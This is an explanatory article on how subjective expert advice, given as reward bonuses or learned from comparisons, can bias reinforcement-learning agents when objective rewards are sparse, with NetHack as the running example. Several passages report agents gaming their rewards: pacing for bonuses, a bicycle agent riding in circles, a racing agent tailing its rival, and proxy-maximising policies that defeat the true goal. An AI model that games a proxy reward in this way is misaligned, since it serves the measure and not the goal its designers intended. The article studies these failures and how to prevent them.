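# How subjective expert advice biases reinforcement learning when objective rewards are sparse

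## Reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, and why experts are asked for advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most numerical reward. Its designers decide what earns reward. The simplest kind is an objective reward, which they compute from a measured outcome, such as a game won or money earned, without anyone having to judge the behaviour itself. In many environments, objective rewards are so rare that the agent seldom learns whether it has done well, and the designers then ask experts in the field for advice.

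Such advice is often subjective, meaning that it rests on an expert's beliefs, tastes or partial knowledge rather than on a verified outcome. It can greatly speed up learning, but it can also produce advice bias, a systematic difference between what the advice leads the agent to do and what the people responsible for the agent would want it to do. Research on this problem is spread across work on extra rewards, agents that take advice, learning rewards from people, and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

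### The basic concepts

In a simple example, an agent starts in room 1 of a five-room corridor with a treasure in room 5. The agent's *state* is the situation it is in, here the room number, and its *actions* are a step left and a step right. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a *reward*, which is 1 for entering room 5 and 0 for every other step. The run ends when the agent enters room 5. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, such as "always go right".

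The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes right from room 1 collects the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. Under "always go right", the values of rooms 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Value differs from reward. The step from room 2 into room 3 earns a reward of zero, but room 3 has a value of 0.9 because the treasure is close.

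Actions also have values. *GUIDE*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Ji and colleagues on training agents with live human feedback, defines an action's value in the usual way, as the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. In room 3, going right is worth 0.9, while going left and then turning back is worth 0.729. An agent that knew these values could just pick the action with the larger one each time, and much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating them from experience.

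The word "expected" matters when outcomes depend on chance. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, with a return of 10 for a safe trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A way of driving that ends in a crash one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent trained on this reward chooses it over staying parked.

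### Sparse rewards and open-ended environments

Until the agent in the corridor first reaches the treasure, every reward it sees is zero, so it has no reason to prefer right over left. With only five rooms, it will soon reach the treasure by chance. A *sparse reward* creates the same problem on a larger scale because it is zero almost everywhere and arrives only after long sequences of actions. Muslimani and colleagues observe that sparse rewards are simple to state, but designers use them less in practice because current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals.

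The running example is NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which a hero descends through a dungeon of more than 50 levels, retrieves an amulet, climbs back out and offers the amulet to a god. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a test environment for reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses from 93 actions. The program generates new levels for each game, so a player is very unlikely to meet exactly the same situation twice. Expert players usually need tens of thousands of turns to win, and an average winning game can easily take hundreds of thousands. Death is permanent, so if the objective reward is the win itself, an agent can play well for days of game time, make one mistake, and receive the same zero as an agent that made no progress.

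Researchers often set smaller tasks inside the game, and some of these also have sparse rewards. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes one in which the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a character called the Oracle and zero otherwise. The Oracle's exact location varies from game to game.

NetHack is also an *open-ended environment*, one with so many situations and strategies that nobody can list them or know the best behaviour in advance. (Some researchers, as in *Craftax* (2024), use "open-ended" for learning that continues indefinitely without guidance.) Küttler and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with one obstacle, the island where the monster Medusa lives. The hero has to cross water that rusts metal armour and wipes scrolls blank, and a kraken may drown the hero. A can of grease protects against all three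 dangers, but if the can is cursed, the grease gets on the hero's hands and the weapon slips out of them. Alternatively, the hero can freeze the water with magic. Medusa's gaze then kills at once unless the hero has covered their eyes with a towel or holds up a mirror. The game has over 450 items and 580 types of monster, and many of them interact in this way.

Programs can nevertheless win NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won in September 2026, on its third attempt and with access to the game's source code. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, claim that the search tool of their company, Antithesis, finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of randomly generated games. Neither program started with no knowledge and learned from wins alone. Agents of that kind still struggle with NetHack,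 according to *BALROG* (2024), which attributes the difficulty to the sparse reward, the game's length and randomness, and credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to a late reward.

### Why a sparse reward invites advice

Suppose an agent succeeds only if it makes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. If it chooses at random, it succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. At one attempt per second, that would take about twelve days, and with 40 choices it would take about 35,000 years. Until the agent first succeeds, every attempt earns the same zero, whether it went wrong at the first choice or the last.

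Expert advice can greatly shorten the search. If an expert supplies the first ten choices, the agent has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations left to search. A small reward from the expert after every correct choice helps even more, because each failed attempt then reveals one choice that was wrong. With only 20 choices to correct, an agent that remembers its mistakes succeeds by its twenty-first attempt at the latest. But if one of 20 recommendations is wrong and the agent always obeys, its chance of success drops from one in a million to zero.

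Real tasks are usually easier than this model. They allow more than one route, and agents apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Designers can also reward the agent for reaching states that are new to it, which requires no expert. Sometimes a lot of practice is enough. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained an agent from scratch for 20 billion steps on Craftax, a research game with dungeons and monsters, and it reached 71% of the maximum possible return. This is good evidence that complex games don't always require advice. It is weaker evidence about truly sparse rewards, because the return in Craftax comes in instalments, unlike the reward for winning NetHack.

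When practice is too slow or expensive, experts can help in three main ways. They can give *extra reward*, adding points to the objective reward for behaviour they think is promising. They can give *action advice*, recommending what to do in a given state, either directly or through demonstrations. Or they can make *comparisons*, choosing the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the agent has to infer what they approve of from many such choices.

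These forms of advice require different abilities from the expert. A demonstration requires someone who can do the task. Many demonstrations are available for NetHack, and Küttler and colleagues point to a public archive of over five million recorded human games. Comparisons only require someone who can judge how well an agent performs a task, which Zhang and colleagues note people can often do even when they could not perform the task themselves. In their system, a person hovers a mouse over a scale while watching the agent play, and the software adds the position on the scale to the sparse reward at every step.

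Expert knowledge is appealing because it can help agents make more progress in training. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026), agents gained about seven times as much dungeon depth during training when they could call on ready-made routines for tasks such as exploring and fighting. In applied work, though, the expert seldom writes the code. Muslimani and colleagues describe how someone who knows the task but not reinforcement learning expresses preferences, constraints or desired outcomes, and an engineer turns these into a reward function. A misunderstanding between the two can distort even good advice.

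### Three faults in an expert

The expert's own contribution can go wrong through random error, systematic error or different values, and these call for different remedies.

Random error is inconsistency, as when an expert looks at the same case twice and gives two different answers. It reduces accuracy more than one might think. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The investigator, Lewis Goldberg, then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements and tested both on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. All the medical knowledge in the models came from the clinicians, so the improvement must have come from applying that knowledge the same way every time.

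Systematic error pushes judgments in one direction, so asking the same expert again repeats the mistake. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts who, despite ample experience, gave too much weight to whether a player looked the part.

In the third case, the expert may be right about the facts but have a different goal from the agent's designers. Some NetHack players take on voluntary restrictions, such as finishing the game without ever wearing armour. Their advice to leave armour on the floor suits that goal, but it would hurt an agent whose designers only want it to win. Similarly, anyone in the car example who would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash has different priorities from those in the reward function, even if they agree that the chance is one in ten.

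The distinction between bias and random error matters because averaging more ratings reduces only the random error. Suppose an expert's rating of an action is q + b + ε, where q is the rating that the designers' own aims would justify, b is a constant bias and ε is random error with standard deviation σ. If the random errors are independent, the average of n ratings is off by b plus a random error of typical size σ/√n. With σ = 10 and b = 5, averaging a hundred ratings reduces the typical random error to 1 but leaves the bias at 5. The bias may come from a mistaken belief or from different values, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. Better information can correct a mistaken belief, but it does not resolve a difference in values and may make the expert more effective at steering the agent the wrong way.

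Software can also do the averaging. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to imitate each person's feedback, and after ten minutes the network takes over from the person. Going by Goldberg's result, the network might well be more consistent than the person it imitates. It would presumably also keep that person's bias and apply it for as long as training lasts.

### Why experts hold opinions instead of knowledge

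An agent in an open-ended environment with sparse rewards needs experts because it has seen too few outcomes, and the experts go wrong partly because they have seen too few as well. Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposing schools of thought about expert judgement, agreed on when professional intuition deserves trust. They describe skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from earlier cases. This can only work if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and if the expert has had a long time to learn them, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

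Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Long-term political forecasters do not, and the experts in Philip Tetlock's study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Many professionals fall in between, with what Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill in some parts of a job but not in others. Financial analysts, for example, get useful feedback on short-term questions, but the feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

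In NetHack, a player learns within a few turns whether it was wise to attack a particular monster. But the effect of spending the early game collecting one kind of equipment instead of another shows only in the final result, thousands of turns later, after many other decisions and a good deal of luck. A sparse reward gives an agent similarly late and unclear feedback. A player's advice on fights is therefore likely to be fairly reliable, and the same player's advice on strategy closer to opinion. An agent with a sparse reward needs the strategic advice most, because it can't easily learn strategy by itself either.

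Kahneman and Klein do not draw this conclusion, and it goes beyond their argument in several ways. They wrote about the intuitive judgements of professionals, but someone advising an agent can also calculate, consult records or read the source code, which Ryan and colleagues describe as practically a rite of passage among NetHack enthusiasts. Kahneman and Klein also count chess, bridge and poker among the regular environments in which skill develops, although a chess player learns the result only at the end of the game. A late reward evidently does not prevent expertise if people can play often enough.

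In NetHack, a reward that is sparse for the agent may not be sparse for an expert. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) notes that people often need years to win for the first time, even with the help of a detailed wiki. Yet Küttler and colleagues cite a streak of 61 consecutive human wins, and for whoever achieved that, the reward was hardly sparse. The best players clearly have knowledge and not just opinions, though Küttler and colleagues quote a remark that experienced players still routinely discover new tricks. It is much safer to infer that experts are unreliable from scarce feedback when the outcome is rare for everybody, as with decisions whose consequences take decades to appear.

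Kahneman and Klein found that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, since it often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than how good it is. They recommend considering how regular the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn it. On their evidence, a training scheme that gave more weight to the more confident adviser would sometimes favour the one with less information.

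## Expert advice given as extra reward

In *reward shaping*, experts add points to the objective reward to speed up learning. Training pushes the agent towards the largest total reward, whatever the source of the points, so the agent can learn to collect a bonus for its own sake even though the expert intended it as a hint.

### How a bonus changes the best policy

In the five-room corridor, suppose an expert knows that the treasure lies to the right and adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step right. The advice is correct in every room. However, the agent can collect the bonus, step back left at no cost, and collect the bonus again on its next step right. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus on every second step of this endless loop is worth

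0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0

Entering the treasure room earns a reward of 1 and a final bonus of 0.1, then ends the run. The best policy under the combined reward is therefore to move back and forth in front of the treasure without ever taking it.

The outcome depends on the discount factor γ, which the expert probably never sees. With γ = 0.9, the same loop is worth only about 0.5, and the agent does better by taking the treasure. The bonus would have to exceed about 0.27 for pacing to be the better choice, while at γ = 0.99 anything above about 0.02 is enough. An expert who suggests "a small bonus for going right" can't tell whether it is small enough without knowing how the engineer has set γ.

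In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

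Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simpler setting in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). Their agent started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and received an objective reward only for reaching the bottom right corner, with a limit of 10,000 steps. They added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 runs, the agent's performance got worse with practice because it was getting better at collecting the bonus. More training does not correct this kind of bias, because the agent is learning correctly from a reward whose best policy differs from that of the objective reward.

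The same team also tried a bonus on a task where the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The agent earned the bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This did much less damage than the bonus on the grid, because going round in a loop does no harm when the aim is to keep going as long as possible. The bonus still changed the best behaviour. An agent that held the pole perfectly upright would earn no bonus, so the combined reward favours letting the pole lean and correcting it.

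### Bonuses that cancel out

Pacing pays in the corridor because the expert rewards steps right without charging for steps left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus in which the gains and charges cancel on every possible route. The expert gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

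F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the next one −γΦ(s₁), and every later potential cancels in the same way except the last. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and it reduces to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

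If the run never ends, γᴺ shrinks the first term towards zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run does end, the designers can make the first term zero by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's value from a given state changes by the same amount, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

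In the corridor, an expert might give rooms 1 to 4 the potentials 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the treasure room zero. With γ = 0.99, a step from room 2 to room 3 then gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.098, and the step back gives a penalty of 0.101. The last step into the treasure room gives a penalty of 0.3, leaving 0.7 of the treasure's reward. In the discounted return, this penalty cancels the earlier bonuses, so an agent that goes straight from room 1 to the treasure has a return of 0.970, the same as without bonuses. An agent that paces between rooms 1 and 2 forever has a return of zero.

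Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the shift by −Φ(s) holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonuses is also nearly optimal without them. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier version of the result to work by Porteus in 1975.

An expert can supply potentials without knowing the best policy. One of the experiments that Klassen describes uses a grid in which every step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. The potential of a square is minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of the cost still to come. In a harder version, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag. (The ideal potential for a state would be its value under the best policy, but anyone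 who knew that would hardly need the agent to learn.)

Some later work does assume an expert of this kind. In the teacher-driven methods of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), the expert already knows the optimal policy and its value function, and designs rewards that lead the agent to that policy quickly. This assumption is reasonable for a small maze, but nobody has such knowledge of an open-ended environment, so potentials there can only be estimates.

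### The conditions of the guarantee

The guarantee is easy to break by accident at the end of a run. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonuses, the agent receives 1000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore makes the wrong choice whenever γ is greater than 10/99 (about 0.1), and designers almost always use a much higher γ.

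The cause is the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the run ends and therefore on the agent's actions. Grześ shows that designers must set the potential to zero wherever a run stops. An earlier suggestion, to give no bonus for the final step, does not solve the problem, because a misleading difference in potential could also occur one step before the end. The zero-potential rule also applies to runs that stop because time is up. The state the agent is in at that moment counts as final, even if it has an ordinary potential in other runs.

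Without discounting (γ = 1), Klassen's account also requires a final state that every policy eventually reaches, that the agent can never leave, and that brings no more reward. Otherwise, the sum of rewards may have no definite value to compare.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designers know more about how the environment responds to actions, potential-based bonuses are the only ones certain to leave the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses can still be harmless, as the 0.1 for stepping right was in the corridor at γ = 0.9. But designers have to know the environment to tell whether a bonus is harmless, and in an open-ended one they can't check every loop.

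### Accepting any kind of advice

Potentials describe states, but experts often want to give advice about actions. Designers can extend potentials to cover actions, but this does not always preserve what the expert meant. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets the potential to 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the undiscounted bonus is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice has no effect. The expert would prefer to name a bonus directly and have the software make it safe.

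Their method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, was an attempt to do this. While the agent learns the values of its actions, the program learns a second set of numbers, Φ(s, a), for each state s and action a. It trains them on the expert's bonus with the sign reversed, so that after enough learning they satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R_expert(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_expert(s, a). The left side has the form of a potential-based bonus, and the right side is the bonus that the expert asked for.

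When potentials depend on actions, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s, a) instead of −Φ(s). This amount differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the relevant potential was the one at the start of training. By this argument, if all potentials started at zero, there would be nothing to add back, and any advice would be safe.

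Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this step was wrong. The sum of future bonuses begins when the agent makes its choice, not when training begins. By then, the potentials have changed, so the correct amount to add back is the current Φ(s, a). The original argument holds only for the first state and action of training. An agent that adds nothing back chooses according to the value of the objective reward plus the learned value of the advice, much as if the designers had added the expert's bonus directly to the reward.

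In hindsight, the converse from 1999 was a reason to doubt the method. A method that reproduces any bonus on average will also reproduce bonuses that change the best policy. The original experiments did not reveal this because they used only helpful advice.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method with harmful advice on a grid of four squares. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, and the "expert" gave it 1 for every move away from the goal. Even with a discount factor as low as 0.3, a loop is attractive, because a bonus of 1 on every second step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. Averaged over 50 repetitions, agents using the original method failed to settle on the shortest path, and more random exploration early in training did not help.

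Adding back the current potential fixed this, and the agent found the shortest path despite the harmful advice. But when the researchers gave the corrected agent good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to a mismatch in timing. Under steadily positive advice, the potentials become more and more negative, so the potential the agent adds back is more negative than those that shaped its earlier rewards. The correction is therefore too large and discourages the actions the expert recommended.

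### Learning the advice separately and fading it out

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a simpler method, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES. It leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of action values, Q, from the objective reward and a separate set, A, from the expert's bonuses. (They store the second set with its sign reversed, which makes no difference.) When the agent is not exploring at random, it picks the action with the largest

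Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every run until it reaches zero, so a larger C keeps the advice in use for more runs. Once ξ is zero, the advice no longer directly influences the agent's choices. The agent's estimates in Q never include the bonuses.

On the four-square grid, PIES found the shortest path even with the harmful expert and learned somewhat faster with the helpful one. The improvement was small because an agent without advice also solves this problem within a few runs. On the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task, PIES with good advice clearly learned faster than an agent without advice.

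The researchers chose C according to the quality of the advice, which makes these results less reassuring. On the four-square grid, they used C = 5 for the harmful expert and C = 50 for the helpful one, so the bad advice faded after about five runs and the good advice after about fifty. The paper discloses this, but the hard case is when designers don't know which advice is bad, since otherwise they could ignore it. The two larger tasks involved only good advice, so all the evidence that PIES withstands bad advice comes from the four-square grid.

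### Letting results decide how long to listen

Two of the same researchers, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), later took up this problem in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. They let the agent decide before each run whether to follow the advice or its own estimates from the objective reward. They treat this choice as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to find out by playing which machine pays best.

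Choosing whichever option has given better rewards so far, with an occasional random try of the other, fails because one of the options is still improving. In a simplified test, one option gave an average reward of 0.5 from the start, like an expert with a decent but limited strategy. The other began at zero and improved by 0.01 each time the agent chose it, up to a ceiling of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95. The improving option needs 50 tries to reach 0.5, and an agent using this strategy always preferred the steady option, even when the other's ceiling was 0.95.

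Their remedy, a method called UPIES, compares the rewards that each option will probably give in the future. It trains a small neural network on each option's past results and restricts the network to predicting steady or rising rewards. The agent adds an allowance for uncertainty to each forecast, which shrinks as it gains experience, and chooses the option with the higher total. In ten runs of 1,000 choices each, UPIES settled on the better option for all four ceilings. When the ceiling was 0.25, it lost some reward because it kept trying the improving option until it was confident that the option would never catch up.

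Lazy PIES (LPIES) and Racing PIES (RPIES) are more cautious. Both choose at random, with equal probability, between the advice and the agent's own estimates until they permanently drop the advice. LPIES drops it when its average return falls below that of the agent's own estimates. RPIES drops it only when an optimistic forecast for the advice is worse than a pessimistic one for the estimates. Neither method ever drops the agent's own estimates.

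The main test used a 20 × 20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal, a penalty of 0.1 per step and a limit of 2,000 steps. The researchers compared three kinds of advice, each with a bonus of 0.1 for the recommended moves. The returns in the table follow from the goal reward, step penalty and step limit, and leave out the bonuses.

| Advice | Recommended moves | Where they lead | Approximate return |
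|---|---|---|---|
| Good | East and south | The goal, by a shortest path | 96 |
| Friendly but suboptimal | East | A nearer corner with a reward of 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial | West and north | Away from the goal until time runs out | −200 |

With good advice, all three methods learned faster than an agent without advice. With adversarial advice, LPIES dropped it at once, while UPIES and RPIES were slowed slightly but still found the best policy fairly quickly. The friendly advice is the most interesting case because it resembles the sincere but partial knowledge of a real expert. An untrained agent that wanders until time runs out has a return of −200, so the return of 3 from following this advice looks excellent. The obvious strategy kept following the advice and missed a return of 96. UPIES recovered almost as quickly as an agent that had never received the advice, and RPIES took longer. Satsangi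 and Behboudian do not report how LPIES did with this advice. It might well have struggled, since it compares past averages and the agent's early runs would lower the agent's own average.

On pole balancing and the video game *Pong*, the advice came from agents the researchers had already trained, and following it again sped up learning. In all of these tasks, good and bad behaviour produce noticeably different returns early on, and the methods need that difference to evaluate the advice. If the objective reward were a win in NetHack, both options would probably return zero for a very long time, and the agent would have no evidence for dropping either. UPIES and RPIES also assume that returns never fall with experience, which is true of many learners on average but not of all.

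### Expert-weighted rewards in OpenAI Five

Large projects have used expert bonuses without relying on an invariance theorem. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota, a video game between two teams of five, and described the system in a 2019 paper. The system's reward combined many signals from the game, as Mathewson (2024) recounts in *The Reward Problem*. People who knew Dota well chose the signals and weighted them based on their own opinion of how much each one mattered and on what worked in tests. They set the weights at the start of the project and, according to OpenAI, adjusted them only a handful of times afterwards.

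OpenAI also trained an agent with only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. This agent learned "an order of magnitude slower" and made little progress for a while in the middle of training. Behboudian and colleagues mention that OpenAI's system went through 180 years of play per day, so learning ten times faster avoids a very large amount of play.

The comparison is good evidence that expert bonuses can speed up learning, but weak evidence about advice bias, because it measures how fast the agents improved and not whether the experts' weights made them play differently than they would have if rewarded only for winning. The win-or-lose reward was also less sparse than it sounds. Every game of Dota has a winner, so an agent playing against copies of itself sees plenty of wins from the beginning, while a beginner at NetHack sees none.

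When such a bonus does mislead an agent, people may only notice by watching its behaviour. Mathewson describes how Sony's researchers rewarded an agent for its progress around the track in the racing game *Gran Turismo*. When its opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow the other car, collecting large rewards without risking a collision. The researchers added a reward for overtaking, which helped. They could see the problem because everybody knows what winning a race looks like. In an environment where nobody knows the best behaviour, people could mistake the same kind of error for a sensible strategy.

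### Agents that stop learning early

The guarantees for potential-based bonuses and for PIES concern the policy that the agent reaches after enough learning. For a standard learning algorithm, enough learning means that the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, according to Behboudian's (2020) master's thesis, also titled *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. No agent does this in practice, and one playing NetHack could not come close because new levels appear in every game. Behboudian also expects poor advice to harm early learning even if the agent eventually finds the best policy.

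*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial value estimates already include the potentials. The two agents behave identically under many common ways of choosing actions. This helps to explain the harm, because an expert's potentials act as a first guess that the agent gradually replaces with estimates from its own experience.

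How long a wrong guess lasts depends on how often the agent tests it. Suppose going left leads to the treasure and going right ends the run with nothing, but the expert's potentials amount to initial estimates of 0.1 for left and 0.5 for right. The agent always picks the higher estimate, and each failure lowers the estimate for right by 10%. After 15 failures, that estimate is still 0.103, so the agent would go right again. The sixteenth failure brings it below 0.1. If training stops after 15 runs, the agent is left with the wrong policy, even though the bonuses never changed which policy was best.

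## When experts reward the means instead of the end

An expert often wants an agent to reach a situation because of what it leads to. Such a situation is an *instrumental goal*, while a *terminal goal* is one that people want for itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would do better to look for a healthier ice cream. She makes the same choice in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from it whether eating vegetables is a terminal goal or an instrumental one.

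The same confusion can enter a *proxy reward*, the reward that an agent trains on in place of what people want. Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments, adding a small reward for an instrumental goal is enough to make the agent perform as badly as possible. This can happen even if everything the expert believes is correct.

### Mixing reward with value

In the five-room corridor, room 4 has no reward but a high value, because the treasure is next door. A proxy that pays the agent for being in room 4 treats some of that value as reward. Marklund and colleagues call this *conflation*. A proxy r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V* if there are numbers c, k and β for which

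c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

in every state, where c is positive and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value, and at β = 1 it is value alone. The numbers c and k allow for a different scale and a constant offset, which make no difference to which policy is best.

The paper ranks policies by their average reward per step over an endless run, with no discounting. A state's value, V*, is therefore the total amount by which the rewards from that state onward are expected to exceed the best policy's long-run average. It is still high wherever large rewards are close ahead.

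### A three-state example

The environment has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In each state, the agent can move or stay. From the common state, moving takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, moving always takes it to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but it always returns to the common state from the terminal goal.

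Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. The worst is −1 per step, for an agent that stays at the instrumental goal.

An expert who knows that the agent must pass through the instrumental goal to reach the terminal goal might give the instrumental goal a proxy reward of +1 and leave the other rewards unchanged.

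| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stay in the common state | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The terminal goal still gives twenty times as much reward as the instrumental goal, but the agent can be at the terminal goal for only one step in 102. It can collect the instrumental goal's smaller reward at every step, so the best policy under the proxy is the worst one under the true reward.

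This proxy has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, but a lower degree would still make the agent prefer to stay at the instrumental goal. The agent prefers to stay once the proxy reward there exceeds 0.198, about a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal, which happens when β exceeds 0.061. For large M and small ε, the β threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it falls as the terminal reward becomes larger and rarer. With M = 200 and ε = 1/1000, it is 0.006. Designers are also most likely to ask for advice when the terminal reward is large and rare.

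Theorem 1 of the paper generalises the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. How large M and how small ε must be depends on the degree of conflation. In a fixed environment, a sufficiently slight conflation does no harm. For example, with M = 20, ε = 1/100 and β = 0.05, the agent still pursues the terminal goal.

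### How comparisons turn value into reward

Designers who write rewards by hand can conflate means with ends, as Randløv and Alstrøm did when they rewarded their bicycle agent for driving towards the goal. Marklund and colleagues, however, are mainly concerned with rewards that a program learns from people's comparisons.

The standard method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip of each pair. A neural network learns a reward function from these choices, and the agent trains on it. To infer rewards from choices, the designers have to assume something about how people choose. In the standard *logistic model*, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

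P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the sums of the rewards within each clip. If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when A's sum is larger by 1 and to 95% when it is larger by 3. Training adjusts the learned rewards until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible.

Under this model, an expert's preference between clips depends only on the rewards inside them. In the corridor, a step from room 2 to room 3 and a step from room 2 to room 1 both earn zero, so the model implies that an expert has no preference between them. A real expert would choose the step towards the treasure. The network can only fit that choice by assigning room 3 a higher reward than room 1, although the true reward in both is zero.

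*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because the scrape carries a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second. In a grid-world experiment, a model based on how far each clip departed from the best possible behaviour predicted people's actual preferences better than a model based on the rewards within the clips.

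*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people judge a clip by its total reward plus the value of the state in which it ends. Suppose such an expert compares two single steps from the same state, one leading to state x and the other to state y. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels, so the expert's choice depends on V*(x) − V*(y). The logistic model attributes that choice to r̂(x) − r̂(y), and the best fit makes the two differences equal.

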